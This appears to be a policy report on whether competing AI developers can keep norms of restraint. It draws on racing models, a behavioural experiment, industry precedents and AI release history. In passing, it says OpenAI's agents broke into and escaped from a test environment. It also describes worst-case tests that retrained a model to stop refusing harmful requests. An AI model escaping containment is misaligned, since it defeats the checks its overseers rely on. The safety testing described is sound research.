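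These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with g still 0.5:

- Below a hazard of 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.05 to 0.15, both are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.
- Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because the leader would slow down whatever its rival did.

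In these equilibria, firms respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let them react to past conduct, as in a repeated game. If the hazard is low enough that a threat to race is believable, the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both value it at least as much as racing. They need no extra patience, because each firm sees the other defect immediately and the race begins before the defector gains anything.

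Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. Safety research therefore makes restraint easier for firms, as well as making models safer.

All of this assumes that the firms start on the threshold, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents suggest they may already be well past it. In the example with a hazard of 0.1, tied firms would pause to let safety catch up only if that took less than about 2.3 years. If it took longer, racing would be worth more to them, because during a pause they would give up growth while their existing models continued to put them at risk. So a pause is easiest to sustain before capabilities have run far ahead of safety.

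### Hidden models and slow news

Developers use models internally before they release them, and rivals may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between when a firm builds a capability and when it deploys it publicly. The lag lets a firm race in secret for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the rival never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

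Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same numbers as before, the limits are as follows:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | None |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.07 | 17 months |
| 0.10 | 4 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

When firms see each other's capabilities only after a lag, joint racing is an equilibrium however long or short the lag, even at levels of danger that would rule it out if capabilities were visible. The case for Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators work inside the companies is therefore strongest when the danger is only slightly above the lower cutoff, where a few months of secrecy can determine whether pacing holds.

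The table probably overstates how much secrecy firms would tolerate, because it assumes that the defector's lead stays the same size after its rival finds out. If AI speeds up AI research, the lead could keep growing. The model also assumes that a hidden system causes no danger until its maker deploys it, which already looks doubtful because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. If hidden systems are dangerous before deployment, secret racing is less attractive to the firm doing it, but it also exposes everyone else to a danger they don't know about.

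Two months earlier, the same economists had studied a harsher version of the problem in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that model, a firm that stops developing can never restart, and only further development creates danger. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

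They also ask what happens if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. In the case they study, both firms would stop at the outset if each were sure the other was willing to stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

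Better monitoring can backfire if it reaches only an intermediate level. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by continuing until it has confirmation, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Monitoring has to be even faster before a firm can safely stop first.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Their answers fit a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others will, though the answers committed neither of them to anything. Fudenberg and Koh show that even two players who sincerely hold this preference can race to disaster if neither is confident enough about the other.

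### How much does the prize matter?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Reaching the end of this period sooner improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

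Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If one rule bound all the labs, they would do best to keep delaying as long as the value of a month was at least the discount rate r, 0.25% a month. They would have no collective reason to hurry for the prize, because somebody would win it at any pace.

A lab that chooses for itself wants much more in return for a month's delay. It keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It can also take the prize from its rivals. With N labs, it accepts another month only if that month is worth at least

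Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is the strength of the contest and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the figure under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
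|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule would nearly halt capability research. Progress continues only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

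Several of these numbers are inputs to the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore calculates what would change under other arrangements if labs raced this fast, but it cannot show that they will.

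How much of the extra risk comes from the contest is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%.

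The calibration fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then makes racing labs settle on 50%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5% to 10%, which are below the second limit. Gan replies that those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model should be higher. Below the 12% limit, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past 50% even without a prize, so a lower danger does not make them more careful.

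### One lab slows, or all of them publish

Gan also calculates what one lab could achieve alone. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. A lab that makes a milder cut, to 10%, achieves a similar share, 30%, of the reduction that a common rule at that level would bring.

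One developer's restraint will spread only if restraint is what economists call a strategic complement, meaning that more of it by one firm makes rivals want to do more too. If it is a strategic substitute, rivals want to do less. In this model, which of the two it is depends on the size of the prize. A lab that is already likely to win a large prize gains proportionately less from going faster, so it slows down when a rival drops back. With three labs, small acts of restraint are complements only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has without it. With four labs, it must be worth more than eight times as much. If the prize is worth less than that, rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the threshold, where rivals do not respond to a small cut, so the drop from 50% to 35% is weak evidence that real rivals would follow.

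Publishing everything is an alternative to a common rule. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move everyone closer to the danger, so no lab could speed up without bearing the full risk. The labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

This would require much more openness than publishing open weights, which need not reveal how a developer trained its model. Gan concedes that real releases come with delays, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. Even a few months' delay would bring back part of the contest.

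The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast each company moves. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from going faster. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 54%, though the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75%. With the same share devoted to safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

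### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in any single round, and a player who chose Safe while the rival chose Unsafe earned only 0.6 points.

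Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then lose everything in a setback. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it less often faced a proportionately lower chance.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that participants would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Most choices were Unsafe even at 60%, where a careful pair could expect more than twice as many points as a reckless one.

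The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In their simpler analysis, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing it too. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the link was much weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

The finding in the title has less support. Each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers did not control for a player's first choice.

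The experiment is better evidence about imitation than about shared danger, because a setback hurt only the winner and the stakes were a few pounds. It suggests that people copy a rival's recklessness more readily than they respond to the size of the risk. If executives behave similarly, one visible defection could damage a norm more than the models of rational firms imply.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with AI models as players. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people, and most models' play was less varied than people's. The study is exploratory, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested an older, smaller model, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about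 how a move would change the state of the race.

### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that self-interested firms can sustain pacing without government involvement if the danger is high enough, but Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to slow down would collapse. The level of danger does not explain the difference. Gan's labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, which is an average hazard of 7.7% a month. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α − β is smaller than the discount rate, so at Gan's discount rate their lower cutoff for pacing would be below 0.25% a month. By their test, Gan's labs face about 30 times the danger needed to sustain pacing.

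In Gan's model, the labs race anyway because each one chooses a single research share for the whole takeoff, so a lab can break a pledge without its rivals responding. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment, and in the main version of their model they see each other's progress immediately. Real developers fall between the two. They can change course within months, but large investments in data centres commit them for longer, and they know little about one another's training. Gan's result is the better guide when nobody can check a pledge, while Fudenberg and Koh's is better when inspectors can check it and the companies believe the danger is real.

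Pacing may be most likely to fail because firms disagree about the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the hazard, but in practice developers' estimates differ. If one firm puts it at 0.02 and the other at 0.1, the first will race in the example above, and the second cannot make pacing work alone.

The models also reach different conclusions about transparency because they consider different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning how capable rivals are makes the race more dangerous, since teams may find that they have no margin for safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that learning how fast rivals are moving usually makes the race safer, because firms can make their own restraint depend on their rivals' pace. Inspectors who confirmed that a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing how good its unreleased models were, would tell rivals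 more about its speed than its capability.

All these models leave out the competitive fringe, which could catch up during a long pause. Even if the leaders only slowed to half speed, a fringe six months behind would catch up in a year, or somewhat later if some of its progress comes from copying them.

They also leave out customers, who might reward a careful developer. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, model users who can pay for press reports on whether a product is safe. Let q be the chance that a report is right, b a developer's gain from each user who adopts its product and c the cost of making it safe. If all users follow the reports, a safe developer earns qb − c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, so safety pays when

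c < (2q − 1)b.

A developer would spend up to 80% of its gain from a user on safety if reports were right 90% of the time, and nothing if they were no better than a coin toss. Reputation could therefore sustain safe products without any agreement between rivals. But once nearly every product is safe, users have little reason to keep paying for reports, and if they stop, developers lose their reward for safety. The model also covers only harm to a product's own users, not a catastrophe that strikes everyone.

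## What informal norms have small groups of rivals kept in other industries?

Other industries supplement the models with evidence from real firms that have had to keep norms courts would not enforce. Price agreements have the longest record. Rivals have also kept norms about safety, which customers to refuse and, in one case, limiting the pollution control they offered.

### How long do cartels last?

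A cartel is a group of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Members can rarely sue a member that cheats, so they have to police one another. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of cartels from 1819 to the 1990s. The average duration was between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample, and individual cartels varied much more. Of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted much longer. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed within 11 months because a major producer would not cooperate, while the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown.

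These samples exclude undiscovered cartels, and researchers who study a single industry tend to choose one with a long or eventful history. Even so, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that secret cheating soon destroys any such agreement.

Levenstein and Suslow also looked at how 50 cartels ended, using in-depth studies of 19 industries. New competitors broke up just over a third, and disputes over terms ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three cartels. In broader surveys, "cheating and disagreement" accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels about market shares. The in-depth studies are probably better for telling the two apart, although they cover few industries.

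Cheating was rare partly because the cartels had set up ways to detect it. In seven of the 19 industries, members sold through a joint agency, so they had little chance to offer secret discounts. Companies in the citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 shared monthly sales figures, and any company that exceeded its quota had to buy the following year from a member that had sold less than its quota. The Sugar Institute, an association of American refiners, let an accused firm present evidence of its innocence.

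Successful cartels preferred such remedies to price wars. In a follow-up study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel's failure as well as a cause. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a threat to race is enough to keep firms to a norm.

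The ability to retaliate still mattered. Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain regions to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow realised they could no longer punish it and began selling in those regions.

The patience of individual firms also mattered. The follow-up study found that changes in firms' own discount rates significantly affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. In Levenstein and Suslow's account, a firm in financial trouble may value money now so highly that it stops cooperating. A developer that must raise billions of dollars to stay in business could therefore be a less reliable partner than Google.

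Coordination was harder when sales were large and infrequent, as big training runs are. American makers of electrical equipment fixed prices in the 1950s, and for switchgear they used a "phases of the moon" formula that gave a different firm its turn to win orders every two weeks. A single order for turbine generators could equal a year's sales, so no formula worked and the managers had to keep talking to one another.

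Some larger cartels lasted longer. In one American sample, 64% of cartels with more than ten members survived at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones. This does not mean that adding firms makes agreement easier, because every cartel in the 1990s sample with more than about half a dozen firms relied on a trade association or government to help run it. Very small groups may also collude without a formal cartel and so never appear in the data.

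### Following a leader in Perth

Petrol retailers in Perth, Western Australia, learned to coordinate through their prices alone. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) followed every station in the city from 2001 to 2015. BP had 22% of the stations, and Caltex, Woolworths and Coles had between 14% and 16% each. Independents had most of the rest.

A state programme called Fuelwatch let petrol retailers monitor each other's prices almost perfectly. Each retailer had to submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and could not change them for 24 hours once they took effect. The government published the prices online to help drivers find cheap petrol, but the retailers could read them too.

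Petrol prices in Perth moved in a cycle. They jumped by several cents, then fell a little each day as stations undercut one another, until one station raised its price again. A station that raised its price before its rivals lost customers, so each preferred to let another go first.

BP took on the burden of raising prices first. In April 2009 all its stations began to raise prices on Wednesdays, and the other retailers followed on Thursdays. In August Caltex defected by waiting until Friday, and the others except BP copied it. BP kept to Wednesdays for four more months, although its prices were 10% to 15% above its rivals' for two days each week. It then switched to Fridays too, and without a leader the cycle became unstable.

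BP rebuilt the pattern in March 2010 with a one-week signal. It skipped its Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised their prices on Thursday, while BP went back to raising prices first, on Wednesdays, at only some of its stations. By January 2011 it needed just 12 to 16 stations to lead the whole city, which made leading much cheaper.

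BP also tested whether its rivals still needed a leader. Ten weeks after the signal, it waited until Thursday again, but Woolworths and Coles held off until Friday, so BP started leading again the next week. When BP repeated the test in 2011, they moved on Thursday without BP going first. BP stopped going first in August 2012, more than three years after it had started.

Perth's average margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 Australian cents a litre after March 2010. Margins were rising across the country, so coordination explains only part of the increase. Compared with other Australian cities, Perth's margin rose by 19% to 64%, depending on which earlier years are the baseline.

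So one patient firm can establish a norm and survive a defection if everyone can see what it does. But BP could try a change on Thursday and reverse it a week later, whereas a developer that holds back a model for three months gets few chances to experiment and may never win back the sales it loses to a rival.

More visibility doesn't always help rivals coordinate. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025), Byrne, de Roos and colleagues studied a separate fuel market case and found that competition softened after one retailer lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. They argue that without that data, the retailer was in effect committed to its own prices.

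### Two safety programmes

The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme set environmental and safety codes for members. It was meant partly to repair the industry's reputation, according to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

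A shared reputation gives firms a reason to cooperate, but Lenox describes three ways it also tempts them to cheat. A company with a bad record may join an industry programme to benefit from the other members' good name (adverse selection). A member may do less once it has the programme's label (moral hazard). A company outside the programme gains from the industry's better image without contributing to it (free riding).

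In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members. Supporters of such programmes had predicted that membership would make good environmental practice normal, while critics had predicted that firms would exploit any programme that could not punish them. The evidence favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

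The chemical industry became cleaner over time, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme.

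American nuclear operators took a stricter approach when they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island reactor accident. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the inspections are intrusive and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, but a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

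INPO gives each plant a numerical grade and keeps its reports confidential, according to a talk by Ellis, its former chief executive. Other chief executives still put pressure on an operator that lags, and a poor grade can raise its insurance premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also has access to the evaluations. GAO, which audits for Congress, noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over operators, and it found no evidence that the regulator was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

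Operators also had an unusually direct interest in one another's safety. Under a federal nuclear liability law, they share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, an arrangement that Devanney, a blogger and critic of the regulator, calls a "suicide pact". Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO has a good reputation, but its effect is hard to measure. All the operators belong, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and Three Mile Island led to changes in federal regulation at the same time. Most operators sold electricity in separate territories in 1979, so a company that spent more on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to another operator.

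### Three companies in four days

Technology companies copied one another much faster when they limited police use of facial recognition. On Monday 8 June 2020, during the protests over the police murder of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. On Wednesday Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its software, as EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) recorded. On Thursday Microsoft ruled out sales to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights, according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (2020).

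IBM gave up little by complying, since its facial recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. The companies' announcements were also easier to see than what they actually did. AI Business noted that IBM would not say whether it might still do custom work for law enforcement, and that Amazon's wording covered "police" but perhaps not other agencies.

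Shortly before its one-year halt was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely, according to Crockford and Takei of the American Civil Liberties Union. Microsoft's limit had no fixed end date because it depended on Congress, and IBM presented its withdrawal as permanent.

The three companies were probably not keeping a norm with one another. Amazon and Microsoft tied their limits to legislation rather than to what rivals did, and all three were responding to the same protests. IBM's announcement may have made it more embarrassing for the others to do nothing. Their restraint did not keep the technology from police, however. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* found that other vendors were still selling it.

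### DNA makers and the firms outside

Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem with outsiders. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the mid-2000s private developers had written software to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards, as GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* recounts. Members pay for checks on both the sequence and the customer, and they risk losing impatient buyers to companies that don't run them.

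The norm has lasted for 17 years among willing companies, but some others have not adopted it. The policy group ARI (2026) quotes the head of Twist Bioscience, a large manufacturer, as saying that most DNA companies are "good actors" but some are not. In recent tests, several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer.

A few careless suppliers can undo much of what the others achieve, because a person with bad intentions needs only one. This also makes transparency risky. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, but they also want enough secrecy that a criminal can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. Publishing a league table of compliance would help honest rivals police the norm,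 but criminals could use it to find those suppliers.

DNA manufacturers that screen have asked for a law requiring the others to screen too. In June 2026 the leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

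They have since won part of what they asked for. In 2024 the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding. A year later it ordered a replacement for the rules, then missed its own deadline and issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists will have to buy only from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

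It still doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns of another gap, which is that somebody could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them together (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Congress is considering two bills that could extend screening to the whole market.

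### A norm that held safety down

Rivals can also agree to be less careful. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded for five years over exhaust cleaning in diesel cars. The cleaning systems inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

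According to the European Commission, the companies coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and the distances cars could travel between refills, and shared their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. They already had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said they had avoided competing to use the technology's full potential, in a statement reproduced in Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*.

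This arrangement was easier to keep than a norm of extra caution. Smaller tanks saved the companies money and space, and a rival could check a tank's size once the car was on sale. A defector could have advertised a cleaner car, but its customers would have had to accept a bigger tank or more refills, mostly for other people's benefit.

The agreement also qualifies the view of Ivaldi and colleagues that firms are very unlikely to collude on research and development. Three companies limited a technical development for five years by agreeing on a feature of the finished product that they could measure, so they did not need to watch one another's laboratories.

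Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by reporting the carmakers' cartel on emission cleaning to the European Commission, according to Competition Intelligence's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021). Volkswagen had to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) reports that the Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development.

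### How closely do these cases resemble frontier AI?

| Case | Number of firms | What others could see | Outside backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels | Usually fewer than ten, sometimes hundreds | Often a lot, through shared sales data or a joint agency | Usually none; sometimes a government | Half or more of some samples lasted at least five years |
| Perth petrol | Four large retailers and many independents | Every price, every day | A public price website, meant to help drivers | Stable coordination after three years |
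| Responsible Care | A trade association's members | Membership, but less about conduct | Public pressure; few penalties at first | Weak until the industry tightened it |
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | Detailed inspections, kept confidential | A regulator, insurers and shared liability | Lasting, with a good reputation |
| Police facial recognition | Three | Announcements, but few contracts | Public protest | Amazon extended its limit; other vendors kept selling |
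| DNA screening | A consortium, with other suppliers outside | Partly visible through test orders | Funding rules from 2024, tightened in 2026 | Lasting among members, with gaps outside |
| Diesel exhaust cleaning | Three groups | Tank sizes and refill distances | None | Five years, until Daimler reported it |

Frontier AI most resembles DNA screening when the danger comes from misuse. In both industries, the leaders can add safeguards, but a customer they refuse can go to another supplier. The comparison is weaker for dangers that arise only in the most capable models, because other developers cannot offer such models until they catch up.

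INPO is the most attractive precedent for inspecting AI developers, but the conditions that supported it are largely missing in AI. No law makes developers pay for one another's accidents, and customers can switch between them in minutes. Nuclear operators also faced no equivalent of the open-weight fringe, since nobody can run a reactor without a licence. Voluntary AI safety policies with few penalties resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO.

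Perth is a fair comparison for norms about releasing models but a poor one for norms about slowing training, because rivals can hardly see whether a developer has slowed down. The cartel record applies more widely, because developers must also cope with newcomers and revise their terms as the technology changes. But a cartel member earns more as soon as prices rise, whereas a developer that slows down gives up income now for a safety benefit it may never observe.

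The facial recognition case involved companies much like today's AI developers, and it suggests that they can copy one another within days when the public is watching and the sacrifice is small. The carmakers are a closer match in number and in the technical nature of their agreement. Three AI developers could likewise settle on a common testing standard lower than each would have chosen if safety had helped it win customers.

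## Have norms about releasing models and their weights held?

Norms about releasing models should be easier to keep than norms about training them, because rivals see a release at once. Developers have tried several release norms since 2019. Limits on who may use the most dangerous abilities of closed models have spread among the leading developers, but developers have repeatedly abandoned restraint about publishing weights.

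### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI released the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

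Some other groups followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which makes language software, decided not to release a large model of its own. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a version the same size as models already available. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a model as large as the full GPT-2. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". It was difficult partly because it meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, and because OpenAI often did not know whom to approach at another organisation.

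Two master's students at Brown University soon went against OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 by training their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say they had no experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. They argued that the delay could work only if the model was hard to reproduce, and that if they could do it, so could many others. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Cohen later told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

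When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a Cornell University survey had found the full model's text barely more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Other developers had also released larger models since August. Withholding the full model was by then protecting very little, but OpenAI had kept to its timetable to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Several groups had copied this burdensome practice although nobody enforced it, which is more than a sceptic would predict. But they were mostly research groups with little revenue at stake.

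OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, later disagreed about how to interpret the GPT-2 release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that an OpenAI post from March 2025 described the release as an example of "outsized caution". According to the post, such caution made sense if artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden leap, a view the company had given up. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that view. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, as its current policy of "iterative deployment" recommends. He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release.

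The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the company's motives, since the dangers they list are ordinary ones such as spam and fake news. They don't show whether the delay was necessary. The lack of known misuse over nine months could mean that the model was harmless, that the precautions worked or that nobody detected the misuse. The argument matters for norms because a developer that describes its past restraint as a mistake gives rivals less reason to expect restraint from it again.

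### From LLaMA to gpt-oss

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main models and sold access to them through its own servers. Anthropic and Google did much the same with their best models. Closed weights protect a company's revenue as well as the public, so this common practice is weak evidence of a safety norm.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted them on the internet forum 4chan. The year before, Stability AI had planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

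Meta responded to the leak by becoming more open. It published Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial as well as research use, and a year later it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the best closed models of the time. Its closed rivals did not publish their own leading models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to publish.

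Chinese developers did more to change OpenAI's policy. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best that OpenAI was selling. Within two weeks Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in March he promised one. He postponed it in June, saying only that his researchers had found something unexpected and needed more time. He postponed it again in July, saying that OpenAI had to run more safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are out. The same day, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.

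OpenAI used the time to test how dangerous its own model could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes two methods. In one, researchers retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and found that a bad actor could do this without making it less capable. In the other, they trained it to be as dangerous as possible in a particular field. For biology they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating threats, and for hacking they had it practise breaking into test systems. OpenAI found that the model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. Compared with other open-weight models, it might add slightly to biological danger, but it did not go far beyond what the best of them could already do.

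OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, after a second delay of less than a month. The delay showed restraint, since OpenAI had publicly promised the model and competitors were releasing theirs, but it didn't lead those competitors to wait.

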